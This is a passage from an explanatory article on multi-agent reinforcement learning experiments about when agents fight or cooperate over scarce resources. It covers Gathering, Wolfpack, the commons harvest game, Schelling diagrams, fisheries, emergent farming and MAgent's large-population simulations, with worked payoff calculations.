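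The matrix covers only the policies used to build it. Neither set included a policy that stays peaceful until attacked and then retaliates, like Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliator. These agents could hardly have learned one, because they had no memory. Leibo told Bloomberg News in *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017) that this also kept them from inferring the other agent's intentions.

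### Discounting, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents while keeping the game the same, and found that agents with a higher discount factor attacked more readily. These agents give more weight to later rewards, and an attack pays off only after an initial loss. In the illustrative patch, with a regrowth time of 20 steps, the attacker gives up a quarter of an apple per step for 10 steps and then gains a quarter per step for 25. Discounted from the moment the attacker starts to aim, this is a net gain of about 2.6 apples at γ = 0.99 but a net loss of about 0.8 at γ = 0.9.

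Patience can also favour cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a donation game in which language-model agents gossip about one another's behaviour. Most of the models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 through 0.5 to 0.99. Generous agents in that game lose reward at first but regain it later through a good reputation, whereas in Gathering it is attackers who lose reward at first. Patient agents accept an early loss for a later gain in both games, and the rules determine whether generosity or attack brings that gain.

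In Gathering, a larger store of experience had the opposite effect. Agents that stored a million steps, ten times the default, learned to attack less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience with the rival helped agents more with dodging than with aiming. Attacking a rival that is hard to hit takes longer and earns less.

In the result that drew most attention, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* reports that agents with larger networks fired more at every level of scarcity tested. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that attacking takes more skill than gathering apples. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack, it has to track a moving target, turn to face it and hit it twice. A small network may be unable to represent that skill well enough to make attacking worthwhile.

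In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents act as wolves and chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, and the designers can make a joint capture worth more to each wolf than a lone one. Hunting alone is easier, because hunting together requires a wolf to find its partner or wait for it. Agents with larger networks made fewer lone captures, so larger networks don't always make agents more hostile. The empirical payoff matrices of Wolfpack also included prisoner's dilemmas, so a payoff matrix alone would not have predicted that network size has opposite effects in the two games.

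The difficulty explanation fits both games, but Leibo and colleagues did not vary the difficulty directly, for instance by widening the beam. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) came closer to doing so. It trained pairs of independent learners in a Stag Hunt on a 5-by-5 grid. Each agent earned 25 points when the two caught the stag together and 2 for a plant, and lost 1 for meeting the stag alone. The rewards stayed the same across eight versions of the world, which differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places and whether the stag approached the nearest agent or wandered at random.

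In three of the eight versions, the agents of Yasir and colleagues settled almost entirely for plants and together earned about 4 of the 50 points available. The stag wandered at random in all three, but it also did so in a fourth version where the agents learned to hunt. Identical rewards led to very different behaviour, and the agents most often gave up the better outcome when the prey was hard to intercept. If the same holds for fighting, a designer could reduce it by making rivals harder to hit, without changing the food or the rewards.

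*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* reports a partly similar result for language models. When the shared resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a mixture of different models made dangerous overloads more common. That harm depended on scarcity, whereas in Gathering, agents with larger networks fired more throughout the range of scarcity tested, though they had little to fight over when apples were most abundant.

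### "Highly aggressive" AI in the press

Within days, newspapers were presenting the study as a warning. The blogger Jed (2017), in *News distortion example*, traced how the *Daily Express* turned DeepMind's blog post into a headline about an AI that becomes "highly aggressive" when stressed. The *Express* article linked the result to the downfall of humanity and left out Wolfpack. Proto Thema's *Google's new AI has learned to become highly aggressive in stressful situations* (2017) covered Wolfpack but also mentioned stress in its headline. Nothing in the agents corresponds to stress. The research paper does use the terms "fear" and "greed", as names for the inequalities *P* > *S* and *T* > *R* respectively.

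Some of the replies went too far the other way. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, wrote that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment. Loukides argued that agents will unsurprisingly shoot if a game allows it, and that anyone who objects should build software that can't. That is a fair answer to the headlines, but the agents had the same beam in every setting and rarely used it in some. The experiment examined when shooting becomes worthwhile, and the effects of the experience store and the network size do not follow from the presence of a weapon.

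Utrecht University's REINS project objected that the results were obvious from the games. Its post *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017) rightly points out that an agent that learns to cooperate has not acquired compassion or morality and only "optimises a function". But the post reverses the two results, reporting that more complex strategies led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, so the results were perhaps less obvious than REINS thought.

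### Later tests of the scarcity result

Researchers have reused Gathering many times, though mostly for other purposes. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) fixed the regrowth time at 40 steps and the removal time at 20, and changed the rewards. They trained defecting policies by rewarding an agent only for its own apples, and cooperative policies by rewarding it for its own apples plus half of its rival's. They then mixed the two in different proportions to get a range of policies, and the returns again had the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma.

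Wang and colleagues then gave each agent a second network that used the last 50 observations to estimate how cooperative its opponent was. The agent then followed a policy slightly more cooperative than the estimate. Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both started out attacking. The food supply was the same throughout, so that level of scarcity does not force agents to fight if they can recognise cooperation and reciprocate. However, the researchers built in the rule to reciprocate rather than leaving the agents to discover it.

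Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, put ten agents on a larger Gathering map, with regrowth and removal times of 25 steps each. Language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote the agents' policy as a computer program, saw how it performed, and revised it three times. In runs where the models saw only the average return, they wrote elaborate combat routines. When they also saw measures of equality, of how long the apples lasted, and of how many agents remained in play, they wrote programs that gave each agent the apples nearest to it and never fired.

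For Gemini, total collection hardly differed between the two kinds of feedback, at 4.59 and 4.58 apples per step. A population's average return can therefore be a poor measure of how much its members fight. All ten agents ran the same program, and the models were told to maximise the return per agent, so taking apples from a rival could not by itself raise the score. Gallego's version thus tests how models write programs for a group, and is poorly suited to testing what selfish agents learn.

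Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gallego varied the regrowth time. Other evidence on scarcity comes from different worlds. *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs available to language-model agents that must earn energy to stay active, with mixed results: the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average and the small ones lasted throughout. Closer to Gathering is the twelve-agent game of *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), in which tagging began where apples were very scarce and then spread to more plentiful conditions as training went on. (Some later papers call that game Gathering too. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), for example, "Gathering" has apples that regrow faster when more of them remain nearby.)

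### What two agents cannot show about populations

Removing a rival gains less in a larger population, where all the survivors share its food, and the illustrative patch shows how quickly the advantage disappears. Suppose the patch grows with the population, with five apples per agent and a regrowth time of 20 steps, and suppose all *n* agents can reach all of it. Each collects 0.25 apples per step in peace. Removing one rival for 25 steps frees 6.25 apples for the *n* − 1 remaining agents, while the attacker alone gives up 2.5 apples to aim:

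| Agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's extra apples | 6.25 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Apples missed while aiming | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Net gain | 3.75 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

Food per agent is the same in every column, but attacking leaves the attacker better off with two or three agents and worse off with four. This threshold would be less sharp on real maps, because agents compete mainly with their neighbours. For example, ten agents spread over five separate patches may behave like five pairs.

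The explanation of fear also depends on having only two agents. Two attackers benefit from taking turns because whichever remains is alone. With ten agents, the survivor of a duel still has eight others around it, any of which can shoot it while it aims. The payoff table grows as well. With two kinds of policy, an agent's return depends on its own kind and on how many of the other nine are attacking, so ten interchangeable agents require 20 payoffs, while two agents require four. Every rival in Gathering is also the same red. This hardly matters with one opponent, but in a crowd an agent trying to retaliate could not tell which rival had attacked it.

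## 2017: Twelve agents sharing a resource that can run out

In Gathering, an apple grows back after a fixed number of steps however many the agents have eaten, so two rivals can take food from each other but cannot destroy the supply. Later in 2017, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind put twelve agents in a world where they could destroy it, and found that fighting helped to keep the food from running out. Their paper, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, is about resources such as fisheries, groundwater and pasture, which shrink with use and are hard to keep others away from. Each user gets the whole benefit of what they take, while everyone shares the damage. The usual prediction is that selfish users will ruin the resource, which is known as the tragedy of the commons.

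### The commons game

An agent earns a reward for each apple it collects. A square that has lost its apple can grow a new one only if there are other apples within 2 squares of it, and more neighbours make regrowth faster:

| Apples within 2 squares | 0 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of regrowth per step | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Average wait | forever | 100 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |

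If the agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the map resets.

A small invented patch shows what this rule rewards. Suppose five squares form a plus sign, far from any other apples, so that each square is within 2 squares of the other four. If the agents always leave the same number of apples standing, the patch produces:

| Apples left standing | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
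|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty squares | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| New apples per 100 steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

A lone agent should leave three apples in the patch and eat each new one that grows. At a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 0.1 apples per step is worth about 10 apples now, far more than the three it would get by clearing the patch. If *n* agents share the new apples equally, each agent's share is worth only 10/*n*. With four or more agents, one that can grab all three apples gains by doing so, even if the others would have held back.

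Here *n* is the number of agents that can reach the patch. If a designer adds agents and patches in proportion, and every agent can roam everywhere, food per agent stays the same but the reason for restraint still disappears. This is one way population size could matter by itself.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which describes a collection of test worlds for groups of agents, makes a similar point about the last apple in a patch. A lone agent has no reason to eat it until the episode is nearly over, but an agent in a group may eat it because another agent otherwise will. Perolat and colleagues confirmed the point about lone agents by training one agent by itself on a small map. It came close to the best possible policy and kept the apples growing, so these agents can learn restraint.

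The twelve agents learned independently, using the same kind of Q-learning and the same small networks as in Gathering. Each could fire a beam 5 squares wide that removed any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps. As before, a hit brought neither side any points. In earlier laboratory versions of the game, human players could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues preferred removal because it affects what happens in the game and not just the scores.

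### Four measures of a group

Individual returns are a poor guide to this game, because agents can get better at collecting apples and end up with fewer. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced four measures of the whole group. Let *N* be the number of agents, *T* the number of steps, *R*ᵢ the return of agent *i*, *t*ᵢ the average step at which it collects its apples, and *d*ᵢ the number of steps it spends out of the game. For one episode, the measures are

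$$\text{Efficiency: } U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i R_i \qquad\quad \text{Equality: } E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

$$\text{Sustainability: } S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i \qquad\quad \text{Peace: } P = N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i d_i$$

In an invented example, three agents play for 100 steps. Ann eats six apples, at steps 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 and 90, and nobody tags her. Bob eats three, at steps 20, 40 and 90, and is out of the game once, for 25 steps. Cas eats three, at steps 10, 20 and 30, and is out twice, for a total of 50 steps.

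| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | (6 + 3 + 3)/100 | 0.12 apples per step |
| Equality | 1 − 12/(2 × 3 × 12) | 0.83 |
| Sustainability | (50 + 50 + 20)/3 | step 40 |
| Peace | 3 − (0 + 25 + 50)/100 | 2.25 agents in play |

The 12 in the numerator of the equality fraction is the sum of the differences between agents, with each pair counted twice. In a group of *N* agents, equality ranges from 1/*N*, when one agent eats everything, to 1, when everyone eats the same amount. A sustainability of 40 is below the midpoint of the episode, so the agents found more of their food early on.

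Peace is the average number of agents in play. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) divide it by *N* to get a proportion, here 0.75, that is easier to compare across groups of different sizes. Shots that miss don't affect peace, but they do count towards the beam-use rate in Gathering. With twelve agents and 1,000 steps, a peace of 10 corresponds to about 80 removals per episode.

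### Depletion, then recovery through fighting

Training on a large open map went through three phases. In the first phase, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents started out wandering at random and eating any apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group collected them at close to its highest rate in all of training. Tagging brought no benefit the agents could detect, so they soon stopped doing it and peace rose.

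From about episode 900, the agents were so good at finding food that they headed straight to where apples were densest and ate them faster than the apples could regrow. In a typical episode from this period, every apple was gone about halfway through. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

Recovery began around episode 1,500. Some agents learned to tag rivals when very few apples were left, which let them take those apples themselves. With more training, they tagged rivals even when apples were less and less scarce. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

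Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer agents eating at once. A tagged agent is out of the game for 25 steps and eats nothing, so frequent tagging gives the apples time to regrow. They say that fighting brings the effective population below the environment's carrying capacity, the number of agents that its food can sustain. Each agent tags others to get the apples in front of it, and preserving the stock is a side effect.

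That also helps explain why tagging is worthwhile in a group of twelve. In the Gathering-style calculation, where all agents share one patch, an attack stopped being worthwhile at four agents because the survivors split the benefit. In the commons game, an intruder can destroy a patch as well as take a share of it. An agent alone on the plus-shaped patch saves a stream worth about 10 apples by keeping an intruder from eating the last three. The attack is also easier, since one hit is enough and the beam is wide.

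When Perolat and colleagues retrained the agents with tagging disabled, the agents frequently ran out of apples before the end of the episode, and final sustainability was considerably lower. This is good evidence that tagging helped preserve the apples, but weaker evidence of how, because tagging could have reduced the number of eaters or kept agents away from particular patches. Training eight or nine agents without tagging would help distinguish these two explanations.

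The benefit also depends on what an attack does. In the Harvest game of *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), the beam takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the user. A fined agent can keep harvesting, so the beam can protect the apples only if agents learn from the fines to hold back. In Territory: Rooms, a nine-agent world in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), agents who attack a neighbour's territory permanently destroy resources on the way in, which makes the shortage worse.

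### The recovery depends on how the agents learn

Caftory and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026. With Q-learning they got the same depletion and recovery, though in a single run. Agents trained with PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, depleted the apples and never recovered under any of the settings or training lengths they tried. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports that PPO agents always over-harvested in a seven-agent version of the game.

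Caftory and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. Q-learning agents store old experience and keep learning from it, while PPO agents learn only from what they are doing now. Once everyone is stripping the map, a PPO agent sees only stripped maps, but a Q-learning agent may still have records from when apples were plentiful. If so, the "maturity" that Perolat and colleagues found is partly a product of the learning method, and the rules of the game alone do not determine whether the apples last.

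More fighting doesn't guarantee a recovery either. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trained several kinds of learner for twice the usual time in Commons Harvest, which is based on the commons game, and one of them collapsed into beam fights.

Changing the reward can also preserve the apples without a fight. Caftory and colleagues ranked whole episodes by a group measure such as efficiency, and trained a network to predict which of two episodes would rank higher. The network's step-by-step predictions then replaced the apples as the reward for five PPO agents. In one version, the network learned to give less reward for eating an apple with no others around it, though it was never given the regrowth rule. These agents avoided the depletion that occurred with ordinary PPO agents. When the ranking combined efficiency with peace, peace rose and efficiency did not fall, so the trade-off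 between peace and food in the 2017 experiment comes from selfish rewards rather than from the environment.

### Territory, walls and inequality

To see whether an agent would learn to keep others out, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others away and harvested sustainably inside its territory. The eleven unarmed agents generally used up the apples on the rest of the map. The armed agent collected more apples than they did while covering less ground.

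The armed agent had the same reward and learning rule as the others, but it could count on finding the apples it left uneaten when it came back later. This put it in nearly the same position as the lone agent on the small map. The result also suggests that an agent can preserve food by using tagging to guard particular patches, since one tagger cannot keep many rivals out of play at once.

In another experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the maps differed in their walls. On one map, walls enclosed each apple-growing region except for a single entrance. A second map had three entrances per region, and a third had no walls. All three had the same number and arrangement of apples. Returns were more unequal on maps where agents could more easily keep others out of a region. The first agent to learn how to hold a region took most of the rewards for a long time, though the others eventually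 caught up on the single-entrance map. They never caught up on a fourth map, which also had single entrances but had one region that was richer than the rest.

This is one of the cleaner experiments in the field because the walls varied while the number of agents and the food stayed the same. It fits Brown's idea of economic defendability, since an agent in a room with one door can repel every rival from the same spot. However, the experiment measured inequality, which can be high even when there is little violence, because a guard seldom has to fire if the other agents learn to stay away from the door.

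Agapiou and colleagues later built such rooms into a standard test, Commons Harvest: Closed. They note that agents could in principle take turns in the rooms, which would produce as many apples without the inequality, but they had never seen agents learn to do this spontaneously.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

Perolat and colleagues used a diagram that the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973, because the two-by-two payoff table that Leibo and colleagues used for Gathering does not work for twelve agents. The diagram applies when each agent has two options and its return depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others choose each option. One curve shows an agent's return from tagging and another shows its return from not tagging, for every possible number of non-taggers among the other agents.

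With four agents and invented numbers, the two curves might contain these values:

| Other agents that don't tag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples for an agent that tags | 50 | 62 | 80 | 85 |
| Apples for an agent that doesn't | 45 | 52 | 40 | 25 |

To read it:

1. Compare the two values in each column. Tagging brings more apples in all four, so an agent does better by tagging whatever the others do.
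2. Find where this leads. All four agents tag, and each gets 50 apples, or 200 in total.
3. Work out the total for every possible mixture. With no, one, two, three and four non-taggers it is 200, 231, 264, 205 and 100, so the group does best when two agents tag and two don't.
4. Check whether the best mixture can last. Each of its non-taggers gets 52 apples, but would get 62 by starting to tag. If one switches, the other is left with 45 and would get 50 by switching too, which brings everyone back to 200.

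*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses these diagrams to define a minimum viable coalition, the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everyone defected. If not tagging counts as cooperation, the number here is two, because two non-taggers get 52 each, compared with 50 each if everyone tags.

The real diagram, from policies after 3,000 episodes of training, has a similar shape. Taggers do better than non-taggers at every point, so no agent gains by stopping, and the only equilibrium is for all twelve to tag. But the average return is highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers.

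The group does best with five taggers, so some tagging benefits it, but the agents tag too much. Tagging is therefore not simply the selfish choice, nor peace simply the cooperative one. This fits awkwardly with formal definitions of a social dilemma. The definition in *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), for example, requires that universal cooperation beat universal defection. In the invented table, universal peace brings 25 apples each and universal tagging brings 50, so the game fails that test even though selfish choices clearly hurt the group.

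Perolat and colleagues also drew the diagram after only 500 episodes. Turning one more tagger into a non-tagger then lowered the returns of everyone else. In the later diagram, once there are more than five non-taggers, adding another still lowers the returns of the other non-taggers but raises those of the remaining taggers. Incentives can change during training even though the rules stay the same, because each curve depends on the agents' skills at the time. The diagram also leaves out policies between its two options, such as tagging only those who come too close to one's own patch.

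### What happens with more harvesters

Perolat and colleagues compared one agent with twelve but tested no other numbers. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) tested population sizes from 2 to 64 agents in a simulated fishery. At each step, an agent chooses its fishing effort, from 0 to 1. It sees only its own previous effort and catch, and it cannot attack other agents.

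If *S* is the size at which an unfished stock settles, *N* agents at full effort take a fraction *N*/(2*S*) of the fish per step. What remains then grows, by a factor of up to *e* ≈ 2.72 when the stock is small. The fish therefore survive even full effort by everyone if

$$e\left(1 - \frac{N}{2S}\right) > 1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad S > 0.79\,N$$

and below *S* = 0.5*N*, full effort empties the sea in one step. Both limits are proportional to *N*. If fish per agent were all that mattered, groups of every size should succeed or fail at the same ratio of *S* to *N*.

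Danassis and colleagues scaled the stock with the number of agents and found that larger groups needed more fish per agent to avoid depletion. Groups of 32 and 64 avoided it only when fish were so abundant that no restraint was necessary. The fishery has no map, so crowding in space cannot be the cause. This is the clearest evidence so far that the number of agents matters separately from food per agent, although it concerns overuse and not aggression. Part of the effect arises because learning is harder in a large group, where many agents are experimenting and changing their policies at once. Theory also gives a reason to expect more overuse in larger groups. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, Vahmian and Paarporn (2026) analysed a model in which several populations exploit one resource. They found that the equilibrium stock shrinks as the number of populations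 grows, though it does not always run out.

Most studies that add agents do not scale the food in this way. In *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), a survival game, agents collected food, drink and stone less often as their number rose. The paper gives increased competition for the remaining resources as one likely cause, even though the designers added creatures along with agents.

Danassis and colleagues then let every agent see a counter that cycled through the same few numbers. The counter had no connection with the fish, but the agents learned to use it as a timetable. In one group of four, two agents fished on the first and third counts and the other two on the second and fourth. Under such timetables, between 28 and 44 per cent of agents fished hard at any one time, compared with all of them in groups of 32 and 64 without the counter. Stocks survived in a wider range of conditions, and the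 catch stayed fairly evenly distributed. The timetable reduces the number of agents harvesting at once, as tagging does in the commons game, but without knocking any agents out.

Guo and colleagues tested eight language models in OpenHarvest, an apple-harvesting game with hidden regrowth rules. In teams of five copies of the same model, all eight models eventually exhausted the apples. In mixed teams, one cooperative agent could not prevent the apples from running out.

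### Farming without exclusion

*Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) lets agents increase the food supply. The world is a 30-by-30 grid with a nutritious plant, a useless weed that crowds it out, and a wild plant that appears at random and has little value. Agents can move, harvest, carry seeds and water, and "protect" the 3-by-3 block of cells around them. Each agent has its own policy, trained by PPO on its own rewards.

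Groups of four learned to farm, pulling out weeds in summer, spreading seeds and water in winter, and wandering much less. They did so only if wild food was scarce and the discount factor was high (0.999 in the successful example), because the work comes long before the harvest. They kept farming even after wild food became plentiful again.

Farming never became established with more than about five agents. Hamon and colleagues attribute this to cheaters, which eat the crop without helping to grow it. But the number of agents alone cannot explain the limit, because the grid and its one water source stayed the same size, so adding agents also left less land and water for each. The limit rose to about ten when agents began each episode where they had finished the last one, perhaps because a farmer could then stay beside its own plants.

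Unlike the beam in the commons game, the protect action does not exclude rivals. Hamon and colleagues describe the crop as "non-excludable", meaning that an agent cannot stop others from harvesting it, and no action removes a rival. A farmer is in the same position as the eleven unarmed agents, and it also has to work for the food it may lose.

Inheritance made farming possible in larger groups. In a second version of the model, an agent that collects enough reward produces a copy with the same policy, and one that collects too little dies. Farming spread even though cheaters could reproduce on the same terms as farmers. The population grew to the model's limit of 32, whereas populations that never discovered farming stayed at about 15. Hamon and colleagues compare the copying to social learning, in which successful practices pass from one individual to another. Copying also gives a successful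 farmer neighbours who also farm, so it loses less by leaving its crop unguarded.

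## 2017: Simulators for hundreds to a million agents

The commons game had twelve agents, and the fishery had at most 64. During 2017, two overlapping teams from University College London and Shanghai Jiao Tong University built simulators for far larger populations. One team released MAgent, a general tool that includes Gather, a world where hundreds of agents compete for food. The other put up to two million predators in a world with prey. Neither team measured how often agents fought over food, but Gather's rules are simple enough that we can work out when fighting should benefit an agent.

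### How one computer can train so many agents

*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a platform that can run up to a million agents on a single server with graphics processors. The world is a grid with almost no physics to compute, and each agent is a rectangle that can move, turn or attack. Training in each of the three example worlds takes about a day on one graphics card, according to the page for the original code (geek-ai, *MAgent*).

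The agents share one policy network. If all 495 agents in the current version of Gather survive a 500-step episode, the network gets 247,500 experiences to learn from. To let the agents behave differently, Zheng and colleagues also give each one an identity, a short list of numbers that the network takes in along with what the agent sees. Of the three learning methods they tried, Q-learning worked best. The agents don't share rewards, though. When one agent kills another, the network learns from both agents' experiences, but the victim's loss does not reduce the killer's reward.

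The predator team also trained the network without the usual store of past experience. A million agents supply a million varied experiences in a single time step, so the team trained the network on those and then discarded them. This saves memory and avoids learning from situations that no longer occur. It might also change what the agents learn, since Caftory and colleagues suggested that old experience helped Q-learning agents in the commons game recover after they had stripped the map.

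### Responding to the average neighbour

Parameter sharing reduces the number of networks, but an agent that tries to take account of what everyone else is doing still faces too many combinations. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an approximation from physics. They write each action as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the chosen action. The average of these lists over an agent's neighbours is then the share of neighbours taking each action. If an agent takes action *a* in state *s* while its *n* neighbours take actions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, its estimate becomes

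$$Q(s, a, b_1, \dots, b_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} Q(s, a, b_k) \approx Q(s, a, \bar b), \qquad \bar b = \frac{b_1 + \dots + b_n}{n}$$

The first step assumes that other agents affect an agent only through its separate interactions with each neighbour. The second replaces every neighbour's action with the average. The neighbours' deviations from the average add up to zero, so only a smaller, second-order error remains. Eight neighbours with 33 actions each have about 1.4 trillion combinations of actions, but their average action is a list of 33 numbers, each giving the share of neighbours taking one action. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as a two-agent problem, in which one agent faces an abstract agent that represents all its neighbours.

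The average leaves out which neighbour took each action, which can matter in a fight. An attack to the left kills an agent if it comes from the neighbour on its right, but not if it comes from the neighbour on its left, and the average is the same in both cases. The proof that the method converges also relies on the strong assumption that, at every stage of learning, the game has an equilibrium that is either best for everyone or a saddle point, where no agent gains by changing its own policy or loses when the others change theirs. The hawk–dove game has no such equilibrium when an injury does more harm than the food does good, because a hawk that meets a dove does worse if the dove becomes a hawk. Yang, Luo and colleagues found that in practice the method seems to converge without this assumption.

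They tested it on a task in which each agent picks a number from 0 to 9 and the group does best when the total is close to 400. With 100 agents, every method did well. With 500 or 1,000, the mean-field methods still worked, but independent learners and the three other methods failed to learn. A larger population may therefore behave differently simply because its agents haven't learned properly. Anyone comparing fighting in a small and a large population needs to check that both learned to gather food.

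### The rules of Gather

The Farama Foundation, which looks after open-source software for reinforcement learning, now maintains MAgent2, a continuation of the original code. Farama Foundation's *Gather* lists the current rules. The map has 200 by 200 cells and holds 495 agents, or about 0.012 per cell. An episode lasts up to 500 steps. Each agent sees a square of 15 by 15 cells, which would contain about 2.8 others if agents were spread evenly. An agent can do nothing, move to one of 28 nearby cells or attack in one of four directions, which makes 33 actions in total. One attack kills an agent, while a piece of food takes five attacks to break down before anyone can eat it.

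| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a piece of food | +5 |
| Attacking a piece of food | +0.5 |
| Making any attack | −0.1 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Each step | −0.01 |
| Killing another agent | 0 |

Farama Foundation's *Config*, which explains the settings, describes the penalty for attacking as a way to discourage attacks on empty cells, so it is not meant to prevent fighting. The same settings let a designer reward agents for kills, restore a killer's health or make dead agents drop food, as in PolyWorld. The list of rewards for Gather includes none for kills.

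### What a kill is worth

Suppose that the rewards add up, as they do in MAgent2's other worlds, and that one agent breaks down a piece of food alone. It earns

$$5 + 5(0.5) - 5(0.1) - 5(0.01) = 6.95$$

points over five steps. Killing a rival takes one step and earns −0.1 − 0.01 = −0.11. An agent that killed ten rivals and ate nothing would lose 1.1 points, so a kill can only pay through food that the killer eats later, or by keeping the killer alive to eat it. The price is low, though. Ignoring discounting and the lost time, a kill is worthwhile if it raises the killer's chance of getting one more piece of food by more than 0.11/6.95, or about 1.6 per cent.

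Killing another agent leaves more food for the survivors, but the killer's share of it is usually worth less than the points lost by killing. With two pieces of food per agent, shared equally, one death among 495 agents raises each survivor's share from 2 to about 2.004 pieces. The extra 0.004 is worth 0.03 points to the killer. This benefit alone would make up for the lost points only if there were almost eight pieces per agent.

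Killing a rival is more worthwhile when both agents are at the same piece of food. Suppose they start attacking the food together, and whichever lands the last of the five attacks gets the 5 points. Each earns about 3.5 points on average before the step penalty. An agent that kills the other first can expect 7, so it gains 3.5 points and gives up 0.11. As the two-agent patch suggested, attacks in a large population should be worthwhile mainly at close range.

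The risk of being killed gives an agent a second reason to attack at close range. An agent that dies loses 1 point and all the food it would have eaten. If that is one more piece, it loses 7.95 points in total. Early in training, a neighbour that acts entirely at random attacks in any given direction on one step in 33, so an agent standing next to it loses about 0.24 points per step on average. That is twice what the agent would lose by killing the neighbour. The agent could walk away instead, but it would give up its place by the food. Every hit in Gather is fatal, so the first to strike has the kind of advantage that made all-out fighting stable in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation.

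### Two accounts of what the agents do

Zheng and colleagues report that trained agents first rush to the food, but try to kill each other when two of them come close. The Farama Foundation instead expects agents to leave one another alone until food is scarce, after which they may attack.

Neither account is based on measurements. The two-page paper by Zheng and colleagues describes what visitors to a demonstration would see, but gives no count of kills and no comparison of different populations or food supplies. The Farama Foundation's account is a prediction. The calculation above fits the 2017 description better, since a contested piece of food is worth killing for no matter how much food there is elsewhere. But the calculation uses the current rewards, and the paper does not list the rewards used in the demonstration.

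The two triggers, scarcity and distance, would also be hard to tell apart by watching, because agents crowd together around the remaining food as it runs out. Kills meanwhile lower the density of agents and raise the food per agent. Counting kills per encounter at different amounts of remaining food could separate the two. If agents kill a neighbour as readily in the first 50 steps as in the last 50, distance is the better explanation.

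Researchers who reuse these worlds often change the rewards, which makes results hard to compare. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2021), for instance, has a version of Gather with only 30 agents, in which an agent gets 20 points for attacking food and 60 for capturing it, and loses 2 for each attack and 20 for dying. One piece of food earns about 150 points after attack penalties, and an agent loses about 2 points by making a kill. A kill is therefore worthwhile if it brings at least a 1.3 per cent chance of an extra piece of food, close to the 1.6 per cent above. However, capturing the food brings in only 60 of the 160 points available from each piece, compared with 5 of 7.5 in the current rules, so an agent has less to gain by killing a rival just before the food is captured.

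Changes to the rewards matter more. *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a MAgent world called jungle in which agents get a larger reward for attacking one another than for eating. Khan and colleagues' survival task gives agents a bonus for attacking in a group. Fighting in these two worlds can be explained without reference to food, unlike fighting in Gather.

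### Predators by the million

The second team removed direct contests between rivals and had predators starve when food ran short. In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) simulated predators that hunt prey on a grid. (Yaodong Yang is the first author of both this study and the mean-field paper.) A predator starts with 1 unit of health and loses 0.01 per step, so it starves after 100 steps unless it eats. Both species reproduce. The predators learn by Q-learning with one shared network, while the prey move at random, according to a later paper by Yamada and colleagues.

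A predator can move, turn, stand still, and join or leave a group. Some prey can only be caught by several predators together. If more than one group is close enough, the largest gets the prey and its members share it equally. A bigger group therefore wins more often, but each member gets a smaller share. Predators compete for food but have no action that harms another predator.

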